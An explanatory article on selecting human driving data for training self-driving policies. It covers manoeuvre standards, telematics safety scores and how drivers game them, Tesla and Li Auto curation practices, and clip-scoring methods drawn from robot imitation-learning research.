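Three cases show how much these standards conflict. In the first, a driver is passing parked cars at 40 km/h when a child runs out 20 metres ahead. The driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops with about 3 metres to spare. In the second, a lorry is parked in the lane beside a solid centre line, the road ahead is clear, and the driver crosses the line to pass it slowly. In the third, a driver has to merge into traffic moving at 30 km/h with 14-metre gaps, and pushes into one, forcing the car behind to brake.

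| Standard | Brakes hard for the child | Crosses the line to pass the lorry | Forces a gap in the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | Good | Good | Good |
| No near miss | Fault | Good | Fault |
| Smoothness and headway | Fault, hard braking | Good | Fault, short gaps |
| Traffic law | Good | Fault, unless the law has an exception | Fault if the other car had priority |
| RSS distances | Not covered by the following distance | Good if oncoming traffic is far enough away | Fault |
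| Raters' point deductions, read literally | 10 | 8, against 9 for waiting | 8, against 9 for waiting |
| NIEON | Good if the response matches the model's | Not covered | Not covered |
| Careful and competent driver | Good reaction, perhaps too fast beforehand | Probably good | Open to dispute |

Most people would praise the driver who brakes for the child, but a near-miss count and a smoothness score both mark the clip as bad. Comparing the driver with a reference driver works better, though imperfectly. The braking model in the United Nations regulation is meant for conflicts between cars, but its timings are easy to apply here. From 40 km/h the model needs 24 metres to stop and would hit the child at about 28 km/h, which makes the human driver look excellent. From 30 km/h it needs only 16.5 metres and stops in time. Slowing down beside the parked cars would have helped more than quick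 reactions, but the model takes the approach speed as given because it starts at the moment of danger. The UK's draft principles do cover slowing down in advance, since they include predicting hazards as well as responding to them.

Legality and safety can conflict in the lorry example. Some countries let drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle and others don't, so the same clip can be legal in one place and illegal in another. RSS has a separate distance for cars driving towards each other. With the same illustrative values as before, a car at 30 km/h and an oncoming car at 50 km/h need about 50 metres between them for both to stop, whatever the road markings. The raters' deductions oddly favour waiting behind the lorry, however long the wait, because waiting loses only 1 point for efficiency while crossing the line loses 2 for legality. In practice, raters seem to use better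 judgement than the scale implies. In one of the examples Xu and colleagues show, the path that eases safely around a bus has the full 10 points.

The merge is the hardest case because, under every standard that covers more than crashes, the driver is either at fault or the result is unclear. Yet a driver who waits for a proper gap may never merge. In a 14-metre gap, a car 4.5 metres long leaves 9.5 metres to divide between front and back. RSS, with the same values, requires 11 metres both in front and behind, so the gap would have to be about 26 metres. The United Nations regulation requires one second of travel behind the merging car, or 8.3 metres, which leaves 1.2 metres in front. However, a lane-keeping system may start signalling if it predicts that a space will open soon.

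Filtering by either distance would remove nearly every successful merge in dense traffic, leaving the policy little to learn from except drivers who waited. A better criterion is how the merge affected the driver behind. On an ordinary lane change, the regulation allows a system to make a faster car approaching in the target lane brake at no more than 3 m/s². The same limit could separate a driver who signals, edges over and gets let in from one who makes another driver brake hard. Checking this requires a rear camera or radar, and a clip that continues for a few seconds after the merge.

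## Choosing drivers by telematics safety score

Judging drivers takes less data than judging single manoeuvres, because measures such as hard braking are more reliable over thousands of miles than in one clip. Insurers collect telematics data (speed, acceleration, location and time, recorded by the car or the driver's phone) and turn it into a safety score meant to predict how likely the driver is to crash. A developer with a fleet can compute a similar score, select the drivers who score above a cut-off and train on everything they recorded.

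### Why a clean record is not enough

Few drivers crash in a given year, so choosing those who have never crashed, though simpler, would do little to separate safe drivers from unsafe ones. US police reported 6.18 million crashes involving 10.9 million drivers in 2024, according to government figures reproduced by the non-profit NSC. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 39,254 deaths, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies that Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles. The average driver is therefore in a police-reported crash about once every 301,000 miles.

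If crashes come at random at that rate, the chance of having none is

e^(−miles / 301,000)

Over 12,000 miles, roughly a year's driving, this gives an average driver a 96.1% chance of having no crashes. A driver with twice the risk still has a 92.3% chance. If a fleet is split evenly between these two groups, dropping everyone who crashed this year lowers the share of riskier drivers from 50% to 49%. Using ten years of records lowers it to 40%, but also removes many drivers who crashed because someone else hit them.

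Counting unreported minor crashes helps only a little. NSC estimates that 23.3 million drivers were in crashes in 2024, including these, and at that rate one year of records lowers the riskier half's share to 48%. Insurance claims are about as rare. *Prescriptive Optimization for Adaptive Auto-insurance Pricing with Telematics Data* (2026) uses a synthetic portfolio that imitates the records of a large Canadian insurer, and 95.7% of the drivers in it have no claim.

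### From sensor readings to a number

A safety score uses surrogate measures, which are events such as hard braking that happen often enough to count for each driver. The program logs an event when a sensor reading passes a threshold. For example, it may log hard braking whenever the car decelerates at more than 0.3 g, which means losing over 6.7 mph in one second.

The choice of threshold matters a great deal because a low one catches ordinary stops at traffic lights, while a high one leaves too few events to reveal much about any driver. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information*, counted millions of events at 0.3 g but only a few thousand at 0.65 g. Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, object to any fixed threshold because drivers differ and change over time. They propose detection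 that adapts to the driver and the context.

The developer then divides the events by miles, hours or braking time to get a rate, and fits a regression that relates many drivers' rates to their crashes or insurance claims. A common form is

expected crashes = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a driver's rate for one kind of event. The fitting procedure picks the β values that make the recorded crashes most probable. Because the sum is inside an exponential, each kind of event multiplies the predicted risk. The regression still needs crashes, but it pools them across the whole fleet, so it can work even though each driver has too few. Finally, the developer rescales the prediction to a convenient range such as 0 to 100.

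Some insurers' models are more elaborate. *Development of Telematics Safety Scores in Accordance with Regulatory Compliance* (Peiris, Jeong and Zou, 2025) uses a neural network to compress all the telematics data into one number. In one of its two methods, the score is based on the difference between a prediction that uses telematics and one that uses only traditional information such as age and vehicle. This suits an insurer that already charges young drivers more. A developer choosing whom to imitate needs a measure of total risk, but this score measures how much safer people are than their age and car would suggest, so a 19-year-old could outscore a 50-year-old who crashes less.

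### Tesla's formula for two invented drivers

Tesla publishes the full formula for its Safety Score, which it uses to set insurance premiums. The current version, 3.0, is based on statistical modelling of more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, according to Tesla's *Safety Score*. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving* (2021) reported that the first version used 6 billion miles and five factors. Here the score is only an example of how such scores behave.

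With the constants rounded, version 3.0 is

PCF = 0.3278 × 1.2590^B × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.1810^D × 1.0301^N × 1.0398^S × 1.0110^U

Score = 118.83 − 57.44 × PCF

PCF is the predicted number of collisions per million miles. B stands for hard braking, T for aggressive turning, F for unsafe following, D for forced disengagement, N for late-night driving, S for speeding and U for driving unbuckled. These seven factors are all percentages except D, which is 0 or 1. A driver with zero on every factor scores 100.

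Dana commutes on a motorway and tailgates. Noor keeps her distance, but she drives in a busy city and often goes home late at night. The table uses the version 2.2 definitions from Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*.

| Factor | Definition | Dana | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Time slowing by over 0.3 g, as a share of time slowing by over 0.1 g | 0.2%, risk × 1.047 | 2%, risk × 1.585 |
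| Aggressive turning | Time over 0.4 g sideways, as a share of time over 0.2 g | 2%, risk × 1.016 | 2%, risk × 1.016 |
| Unsafe following | Time under 1 second behind the car ahead, as a share of time under 3 seconds, at 50 mph or more | 40%, risk × 1.079 | 5%, risk × 1.009 |
| Late-night driving | Share of driving time between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., with later hours counting more | 0%, risk × 1 | 5%, risk × 1.160 |
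| Speeding | Share of time over 85 mph, or 20% faster than the car ahead | 0% | 0% |
| Forced disengagement | 1 if the self-driving system shut off after the driver ignored its warnings | 0 | 0 |
| Unbuckled driving | Share of time over 10 mph without a seatbelt | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted collisions per million miles | | 0.376 | 0.618 |
| Safety Score | | 97 | 83 |

Dana gets a much better score. (With the same inputs, version 2.2 gives 96 and 81.) Someone who followed too closely 100% of the time and had zeros for everything else would still score 96. One likely reason is that a regression estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed. Tailgaters also tend to brake hard, so the braking factor accounts for some of the danger of tailgating. This doesn't make the score worse at predicting how often Dana will crash, but a policy that trains on Dana's clips learns to tailgate.

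Late-night driving may well predict crashes, but it describes when Noor drives, not how. Without that factor, her score rises to 88. Seatbelt use is also irrelevant to a driving policy. A developer who borrows such a formula should at least drop the factors that don't describe how someone drives, and should probably set a separate limit on following distance.

Even Noor's predicted collision rate is less than a fifth of the national rate for police-reported crashes, so Tesla's model probably counts only the more serious ones.

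### How well the scores predict crashes

The best evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, which put cameras and sensors in ordinary drivers' cars and record all their driving. In 2013 Guo and Fang used data from an early one, the 100-Car study, to sort drivers by how often they had a crash or near-crash. The riskiest 6% averaged 3.95 of these events per 1,000 miles, the next 12% averaged 1.75, and the large low-risk group averaged 0.39. If everyone drove the same distance, the riskiest 6% would account for about 31% of events, so the 65% that Mao and colleagues cite from Guo and Fang looks too high.

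Guo and Fang also identified high-risk drivers very accurately, but most of the events they predicted were near-crashes. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* defines safety-critical events as those in which a last-second manoeuvre avoids a crash, and identifies hard braking as the most studied of these events. A score based on hard braking is therefore partly predicting more hard braking when it predicts near-crashes.

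Later work used SHRP 2, a much larger American study of more than 3,500 drivers in six states. Engström, Miller and colleagues (2019) analysed 2,458 of these drivers in *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics*. Their models predicted fairly well who would have a crash or near-crash, but were less successful at predicting crashes alone.

Mao and colleagues looked only at crashes, among 3,440 SHRP 2 drivers. Of these drivers, 810 (23.5%) had at least one crash, counting minor ones in which the car touched an object or left the road. The researchers first used questionnaires on things like age, past violations and falling asleep at the wheel to predict who would crash, then added rates of hard braking, acceleration and turning. Adding these rates raised the AUC only from 0.742 to 0.752. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random driver who crashed as riskier than a random driver who didn't,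 so guessing at random would score 0.5.

Sensor data helped more in finding the riskiest drivers. Among the 10% that each model ranked as riskiest, the share who had crashed was 54.4% with questionnaires alone and 61.3% with sensor data and thresholds tuned for that purpose. Some of that gain may be luck, because the best braking threshold was 0.48 g for finding the riskiest 20% of drivers and 0.70 g for the riskiest 10%, and a real effect would probably not vary that much.

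A developer cares more about the drivers who remain. Removing the 20% of drivers the tuned model rated riskiest would have lowered the share with a crash from 23.5% to 16.1%, and using the questionnaires alone would have lowered it to 16.9%. Fleet developers seldom have questionnaires, but hard braking probably carries some of the same information, since it had the largest coefficient of any predictor in the combined model. The coefficient for hours driven was a close second, since people who drive more have more chances to crash.

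Companies that sell scores report larger effects:

- DriveScore (2025) found, on a billion miles of driving, that the worst-scoring tenth of drivers were six times as likely to crash as the best tenth.
- Angelica Solutions, a consultancy, told the UK Parliament of a tenfold difference in claims between the highest and lowest scorers. Howden, whose score it was, had commissioned the analysis, which covered 1.2 billion miles by young drivers, according to Actuarial Post's *Study proves driving data slashes motor insurance loss ratio*.
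- Soderlund (2026), in *New report*, describes a model from Samsara, which sells tracking systems to vehicle fleets. The 10% of drivers it ranked riskiest had 47% of all crashes, and the riskiest 30% had 76%.

These results conflict with the academic ones less than they seem to. Comparing only the highest- and lowest-ranked drivers makes any score look accurate, even one that ranks the drivers in between badly. Samsara's model ranks a driver who goes on to crash above one who doesn't three times out of four, an AUC of about 0.75. Mao and colleagues got almost the same AUC, although Samsara's model uses about 50 factors and predicts crashes over the next day or week.

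Samsara's breakdown by behaviour also resembles Tesla's weights. Drivers who brake harshly are 1.8 times as likely to crash as those who don't, the largest ratio of the nine it lists. Following too closely has the smallest, at 1.2.

Safety scores predict crashes moderately well and are best at identifying a small group of dangerous drivers. If Samsara's figures hold elsewhere and its drivers cover similar distances, dropping the worst-scoring 30% of drivers leaves a group with about a third of the original crash rate per driver.

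### Roads, traffic and time of day

Hard braking also depends on where people drive. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking recorded by Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes, after allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. If the regression uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking was associated with 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California.

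Other road studies also link harsh braking to more crashes. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* found that each extra harsh-braking event on a mile of New Jersey interstate was associated with about 1% more crashes, and that the events clustered near toll plazas and complex interchanges.

This evidence doesn't show that people who brake hard are worse drivers. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, say their study supports no conclusions about driving behaviour independent of location. At one merge between two Californian freeways, they found a rate of hard braking about 70 times the freeway average and a crash every six weeks. A careful driver who commutes through that merge will brake hard more often than a careless driver on an empty road.

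A score that counts hard braking per mile makes city drivers look much more dangerous than they are. In California, drivers braked hard an average of about 0.03 times per mile on local roads and 0.003 times on freeways, a tenfold difference, but crash rates on the same roads differed only by a factor of 1.5.

One remedy is to compare each driver with the average on the same roads. Suppose two people each drive 1,000 miles in California.

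| | Mostly local roads | Mostly freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on local roads and freeways | 900 and 100 | 100 and 900 |
| Hard braking by an average driver on this mix | 27.3 times | 5.7 times |
| Hard braking by this driver | 20 times | 8 times |
| Ratio of actual to average | 0.73 | 1.40 |

The freeway driver does better than the city driver on raw counts but worse on the ratios. Tesla's formula makes a partial correction by dividing hard braking by all braking instead of by miles, which helps people who have to brake often.

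Time of day needs the same treatment. *Analyzing the Suitability of Vehicle Telematics Data as a Surrogate Safety Measure* found that the ratio of hard braking to crashes differs notably between peak hours, off-peak hours and night. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026), which fits a claims model to synthetic data, gives the example of an evening commuter with a predicted claim frequency of 22%. Eliminating extreme acceleration and braking lowers it to 12%. Shifting the driving to the morning rush hour as well lowers it to 7%, though the person drives no better in the morning.

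Rates per mile can also mislead, because they favor people who drive a lot. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023) found that severe harsh events and expected claims both rise with distance, but less than proportionally. This may be partly because people who drive more get more practice.

Comparing drivers with the local average hides shared habits. If everyone on a road follows too closely and brakes hard as a result, a driver who does the same gets a ratio of 1 and looks normal.

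### Li Auto's 3%

In an interview published as KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*, Lang Xianpeng, the Chinese carmaker's vice president for smart driving research and development, explained how Li Auto selected drivers. The company had just revealed an end-to-end system, and Lang said such a system's abilities depend entirely on the data it receives.

Li Auto drew up a standard for a high-quality human driver. Only 3% of its 800,000 owners, or about 24,000 people, met it. Their data, together with good data the company already had, provided millions of clips, each several seconds long, with camera images and the driver's throttle and brake use.

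Lang said the standard came from his teams "subjectively" evaluating products and vehicle performance. Even highly skilled drivers did not meet it if they often accelerated or slowed sharply, steered suddenly or triggered automatic emergency braking. This rule can also exclude some well-handled emergencies from the dataset, though one hard stop for a child would presumably not disqualify a driver, because the rule applies only to frequent behavior.

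Li Auto's way of choosing drivers differs from an insurer's score, although it uses similar events. An insurer uses regression to fit its weights to recorded crashes, so crash data can show that a weight is wrong. By Lang's account, Li Auto decided what good driving feels like and then looked for owners who drove that way. The 3% are owners whose driving fits Li Auto's idea of its product, and they may or may not be the 3% least likely to crash.

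Crash risk alone would hardly justify keeping only the best 3% of drivers. On Samsara's figures, most of the benefit comes from dropping the worst 30%, and a score with an AUC of 0.75 can't reliably separate the best 3% from the next 10%. A strict cut makes more sense if the aim is a smooth, consistent ride. It also helps a policy that samples its actions, because such a policy copies the faults of the drivers it imitates.

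Li Auto could select drivers strictly and still have enough data. If 24,000 owners each drive 12,000 miles a year, they cover 288 million miles, far more than millions of short clips can hold. But this selection could reduce variety, because the drivers who pass may live in similar places and drive at similar times. Lang described a partial safeguard. When a driver takes over from the software, the car sends back the data, and Li Auto generates similar scenes in simulation or searches its database for them to use in training. Lang also agreed with He Xiaopeng of rival Xpeng that more data doesn't automatically mean better driving.

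The obvious test is to train one policy on clips from the 3%, another on the same number of clips from randomly chosen owners, and a third on clips from everyone except the worst 30%. If the third drove as safely as the first, the strict standard would be improving comfort and consistency but not safety, while reducing variety.

### Low risk is not the same as good driving

Insurers want to know what a customer will cost, whatever the cause, which explains the late-night factor in Tesla's formula. Their data may also be unrepresentative. According to Penn Medicine, about one in four US drivers opts in to a programme that bases premiums on driving, and Peiris and colleagues note that safer drivers are more likely to sign up. A formula fitted to these volunteers may work less well on a whole fleet.

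Timid drivers are a bigger problem for imitation. None of Tesla's seven factors lowers the score of someone who drives at half the speed of traffic or waits a minute at an empty roundabout. That person costs an insurer little, but a policy that copies them will delay other traffic and may never complete a merge when traffic is dense. A filter that keeps only the highest scores probably selects a disproportionate number of these drivers.

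Developers can fix much of this by adding a lower limit. They could require drivers to keep roughly to the speed of surrounding traffic, or compare how long each one takes to get through the same junctions. A regression that includes a measure of timid driving can also detect whether it causes crashes. The FIA, the international motoring federation, makes the related argument that harsh braking is too indirect a signal, so it trained its own driver index on data linked to actual crashes.

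Habits that many drivers share are harder to remove by selecting on safety score. Tesla's factors don't cover stop signs, and rolling through one takes less braking than stopping, so high scorers may do it as often as other drivers. A score could include rolling stops, since Samsara counts them and finds that drivers who make them are 1.5 times as likely to crash. A score based on hard braking is better at removing drivers who often react late, which matters most where the majority's good driving can't outweigh those lapses in the training data.

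### When drivers know the score

Drivers who know the formula can improve their score without driving better. In 2021 they had a strong incentive to do so, because Tesla let owners request its Full Self-Driving beta software if they got a favourable score for a week, as Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* reported. Today the incentive is a Tesla insurance premium that falls as the score rises.

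The early versions counted hard braking at amber lights, which gave drivers a reason to go through instead. The current formula shows how large such an incentive can be. If a driver spends 300 seconds of a day slowing at more than 0.1 g and has zeros for everything else, stopping from 40 mph at 0.35 g lowers that day's score by 9 points. The stop takes 5.2 seconds, all of it above the hard-braking threshold. Driving through loses no points, even if the light has turned red, because no factor covers traffic lights. An emergency stop for a child, from 40 km/h at 8 m/s², loses only 2 points because the formula counts the time spent above the threshold, here 1.4 seconds, and ignores how far above it the braking goes.

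After complaints, Tesla changed the rule in version 2.0, according to Drive Tesla Canada. Hard braking no longer counts when the car detects an amber light. But Tesla warns that the car's cameras can miss a light in bad weather or the dark, in which case the driver still loses points.

Drivers can raise their displayed score more easily in version 3.0, because the app's main screen counts every mile under Full Self-Driving as 100. If Noor lets the software drive half her miles, her displayed score rises from 83 to 92 while her own driving stays the same. A developer who chose human drivers by the displayed score would partly be choosing the people who use the software most. Tesla also calculates a score for manual driving alone, which avoids this problem.

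Some of the behaviour that a score encourages is real improvement. In a randomised trial, *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, the share of miles driven above 75 mph was about a fifth lower among teenagers who received feedback on their driving than in the control group. Hard braking fell by 23% among those whose parents also had training, although that result could be due to chance. People who drive well only while monitored are a problem for an insurer, but a developer can still use their clips because the driving in them is good.

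When a driver runs an amber light to protect a score, that act enters the training data with a high score attached. The simplest protection is to select demonstrations using a measure that drivers can't see or profit from. Drivers can both see and profit from Tesla's insurance score, so a developer in Tesla's position would do better to compute a second, private score for choosing demonstrations.

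## Grading individual clips

A safety score gives every clip from the same driver the same grade. Selecting by driver therefore keeps good drivers' mistakes and throws away a lot of good driving, because bad drivers handle most situations well. A developer can instead have people or a program grade each clip.

### Selecting drivers or selecting clips

Suppose half the drivers in a fleet drive badly in 2% of their clips and the other half in 10%. A grader who judges each clip separately rejects 80% of the bad clips and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

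| Method | Clips kept | Bad clips among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 6% |
| Keep the better half of drivers | 50% | 2% |
| Grade every clip | 90.5% | 1.3% |
| Grade only the better half's clips | 46.8% | 0.4% |

Dropping the worse half of the drivers discards nine good clips for every bad one. Grading individual clips keeps nearly twice as much data, with a smaller share of bad clips, although about half the clips the grader rejects are good. But a grader who catches fewer than about 70% of the bad clips leaves a larger share of them in the data than selecting drivers does, at least if the developer can tell which half of the drivers is better.

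Grading clips can also filter out habits that nearly all drivers share. If every driver rolls through 80% of stop signs, choosing among drivers won't reduce the habit, but a grader can keep only the 20% of stop-sign clips that show a full stop.

A driver's record still helps when a clip is hard to judge. In this invented fleet, only 25% of rejected clips from the better half of drivers are actually bad, compared with 64% from the worse half. A developer who has both driver records and clip grades could therefore require stronger evidence before rejecting a good driver's clip.

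### Tesla's "five-star Uber driver"

Tesla has used human graders to choose training videos for its driving software, according to a passage in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* quoted on Philip Greenspun's blog. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on Tesla's Autopilot software, says in the passage that the new planning network would do better than the average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched and graded the videos. Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do," and Tesla trained the network on those videos.

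This is the company's own account, and its figures are uncertain. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video according to the quoted passage, but 10 million clips according to Teslarati, which reported on a preview of the book. Clips seems more likely, because the team found that the network needed at least a million clips to work well, and 10 million frames spread across a million clips would be only ten frames per clip.

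People can grade enough clips to train the network. It became really good with about 1.5 million clips, which would take 12,500 hours to grade at 30 seconds each, or about six people working for a year. If only one clip in ten passes, grading takes sixty people, which a large carmaker can afford. But labelers can't watch everything that almost two million cars record, so someone has to decide which clips they see.

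The Uber standard is easy to understand but vague. Uber ratings come from passengers, who judge comfort better than safety, and few of them would take away a star for a rolling stop. Labelers presumably also had more detailed guidelines. A company can test such guidelines by giving the same clips to several labelers and measuring how often they agree.

### What former Tesla workers describe

Nine former Tesla labelers and a former self-driving engineer, all anonymous, described a less orderly process in interviews that Reuters reported in May 2026. The labelers annotated good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. Five labelers said that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others above them treated as a low priority. Five said that priorities shifted with instructions from Musk and the engineers, and four said that new projects often followed news reports or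 social media posts about the software's mistakes. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

Most of this footage showed Tesla's software driving, so the interviews are weak evidence of how labelers graded human drivers a few years earlier. They do suggest that a labeler's grade only partly determines what stays in the training data. If managers don't treat speeding as a fault, clips of it stay in however carefully labelers mark them.

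Workers also say that some people's clips got more attention than others'. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* summarises a 2024 Business Insider report based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees, all but one of them anonymous. They said annotators examined clips from Musk's cars meticulously and at times put data from well-known YouTubers and other "VIP" drivers in special queues. Some defended this because these drivers push the software to its limits. If the accounts are accurate, the software learned most about the roads a few prominent people use, even if the labelers graded every clip fairly.

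### Driving instructors as graders

Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025) introduces L2D, an open dataset that the company recorded over three years in 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. Some of the drives are by instructors with at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience, and others by learners with 10 to 50 hours of practice.

L2D has labels for both drivers and clips. Yaak trusts the instructors' skill and says their drives contain "zero driving mistakes". It planned to add a written explanation of what was wrong in each suboptimal drive by a learner. In one example, a learner steers jerkily to stay out of an approaching truck's lane. Yaak says instructors also use an app to mark mistakes and near misses as they happen. From the passenger seat, they can see where the learner is looking, which a labeler watching road video can't.

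Both groups drove the same model of car with the same sensors, in the same places and on the same list of tasks, so L2D is well suited to comparing selection by driver with selection by clip. A developer could train one policy on the instructors alone and another on the instructors plus every learner clip without a marked mistake, and see whether good clips from weak drivers help. However, learners are an extreme case of weak drivers, and driving-school cars usually have a second set of pedals, so the instructor may be doing some of the braking in a learner's clip.

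A program can extend a small number of human grades to a large log. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) did this for a simulated robot arm that puts a square nut on a peg. They trained a network on demonstrations labeled good, okay or bad, used it to score short segments of new demonstrations, and ranked each new demonstration by its share of good segments. The method found 43 of the 50 best demonstrations, while choosing a third of the pool at random would find about 17. The new demonstrations came from the same people as the labeled ones, which made the task easier. A fleet developer could avoid much of the difficulty of grading unfamiliar drivers by having labelers grade a few clips from each of many drivers.

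### Demonstrations that the policy can copy

Other methods do without human grades. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, use the policy's own successes and failures to choose which demonstrations to keep. Their method, Demo-SCORE, works as follows:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run versions of it saved at several points in training, and record which attempts succeed.
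3. Train small classifiers to predict, from the robot's state at one moment, whether the attempt succeeded. Keep the one that predicts best on attempts by the last saved version.
4. Average its predictions over each human demonstration, drop the demonstrations that score below the average for the attempts it was trained on, and train a new policy on the rest.

Every human demonstration in these tests had succeeded, so the method is meant to filter out techniques that work for people but not for the policy. For example, it tended to drop demonstrations in which someone reached for a strawberry from above instead of from the side. On a simulated peg task, it dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and the policy's average success rate rose from 80% to 94%. On four tasks with real robot arms, the success rate rose by almost 30 percentage points on average.

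Chen and colleagues also tried keeping or dropping parts of demonstrations, with almost the same result (93%). Selecting parts is useful for driving because a single clip can contain a careless approach followed by excellent braking.

Driving policies fail much less often than these robots. If a policy fails once every 1,000 miles, collecting 50 failures takes 50,000 miles, which is easy for a fleet or a simulator but hard for a small team with a few test cars.

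A more serious problem is that the classifier's only input is the state. When a robot repeats one task, the states that lead to failure mostly indicate bad technique, whereas in driving they mostly indicate a difficult place. If the policy often fails at busy roundabouts, the classifier will learn to reject clips of busy roundabouts, including those of people who drove well there. Comparing clips only with others from the same kind of situation would reduce this problem.

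A good demonstration can be a bad one to learn from, in fleet data as well as in simulation. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) addresses the mismatch between expert and learner in simulated driving. Fleet data has a similar mismatch, since a person may brake for something the cameras can't see.

### Smoothness, power and information

Smoothness scores need no trial runs. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, start from the finding that skilled human movement is smooth, while hesitation and shaky control add rapid oscillations. Their framework, RINSE, offers two scores:

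- Spectral arc length uses a Fourier transform to split a recording of speed into slow and fast oscillations, then plots the logarithm of each one's strength against its frequency. Jerky movement produces a longer, more ragged curve, so the score is the curve's length with a minus sign.
- Trajectory-envelope distance fits a simple smooth curve to the robot's path and measures how far the path strays from it. It treats the stretches before and after the robot grips something separately, because gripping causes abrupt changes that aren't mistakes.

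For a policy trained on squared error, there is a mathematical reason to expect smoother data to help:

expected error = (policy's action − average human action)² + variance of human actions

with both terms averaged over situations. Training can bring the policy closer to the average human action but can't reduce the variance. Dropping shaky demonstrations can. It also leaves fewer examples to learn from, so at some point further filtering does more harm than good.

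Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, propose a simpler Fourier-based score, the total power of the robot hand's position over all frequencies:

W = Σ |X(f)|²

X(f) is the Fourier transform of the position. A lower W is supposed to indicate smoother movement, but the formula as written doesn't measure smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, W equals T Σ |x(t)|², where x(t) is the position at each of the T recorded moments. Shuffling those positions into a random order would make the movement very jerky but leave W unchanged. W does depend on duration, and following the same path at half speed roughly quadruples W. Unless the software differs from the formula, the score may work mainly because beginners take longer.

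Sojib and colleagues compare their score with two more elaborate methods. DemInf estimates the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) measures how varied the actions are overall, and H(A | S) measures how unpredictable they remain once the state is known. A person scores well by varying their actions between situations but acting the same way whenever a situation recurs. *CUPID* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how the trained policy's performance would change if a given demonstration were given more or less weight.

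| Method | Task | Demonstrations kept | Success with all | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral arc length | Two-armed transport, simulated | 50 of 300 | 39% | 55% |
| Spectral arc length | Hanging up a tool, simulated | 100 of 200 | 63% | 71% |
| Spectral arc length | Square peg, simulated | 50 of 300 | 76% | 72% |
| Envelope distance | Pushing a block, real | 100 of 200 | 68% | 88% |
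| Envelope distance | Pick and place, real | 40 of 80 | 76% | 76% |
| Fourier power | Average of eight simulated tests | 50% | 58% | 74% |
| DemInf | Same eight tests | 50% | 58% | 71% |
| CUPID | Same eight tests | 50% | 58% | 53% |
| Fourier power | Opening a microwave, real | 60% | 15% | 38% |

Some of these gains rest on few trials. In the block-pushing task, 68% and 88% are 17 and 22 successes out of 25. That result is still fairly convincing, because envelope distance also beat random selection at all three subset sizes that Kulkarni and colleagues tried. The designers of a rival method ran the comparison in which CUPID did poorly, and CUPID's own designers might have got better results from it.

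The gains are largest when beginners give the demonstrations. In the four simulated tests with data from non-experts, the Fourier score raised average success from 25% to 55%. In the other four, whose operators were more skilled, success rose only from 91% to 94%. The microwave demonstrations came from older adults who had practised with the controls for half an hour. Most people in a fleet log have driven for years, so a developer should probably expect gains closer to the smaller of these two.

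Scoring speed matters more for a fleet than for a robot laboratory. Sojib and colleagues ranked about 300 demonstrations in 10 seconds, while DemInf took five hours and CUPID six. A carmaker with millions of clips might use a fast score to discard the obviously bad ones and save the slower methods for the rest.

### Smooth but wrong

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth demonstration can still be a bad one. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested how much this matters using a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Bedi introduced defects into 40% of the demonstrations. In one set of tests the defects were subtle, such as tremor, noise or ending early. In the other, the gripper opened on the way and dropped the object, which Bedi calls a structural error.

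Bedi then ranked the demonstrations with seven scoring methods, without using any information about which ones he had spoiled. For each method, he trained a policy on 150 of the demonstrations it selected, so that quantity couldn't affect the result, and ran the policy 50 times. He repeated everything with three random seeds. The table shows the results of four of the methods on the dropped objects. AUC measures how reliably a method ranks clean demonstrations above spoiled ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

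| Selection | AUC | Policy's success |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | | 36% |
| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27% |
| Outliers in the actions | 0.54 | 35% |
| Agreement with the typical path | 0.76 | 37% |
| Distance from the most similar demonstrations | 0.86 | 48% |
| Perfect removal of spoiled demonstrations | 1 | 63% |

The smoothness metric usually gave higher scores to the demonstrations that dropped the object. The outlier method had an AUC of 0.97 on the subtle defects but did little better than guessing on the drops. Only methods based on where the arm went could detect the drops, and the best of them recovered 12 of the 27 points of lost success, or about 44% (Bedi says a third).

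Agreement with the typical path detected bad demonstrations with a respectable AUC, but the policy trained on the clips it selected was barely better than the one trained without any selection. A clip grader's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a policy on its selection and seeing how it drives.

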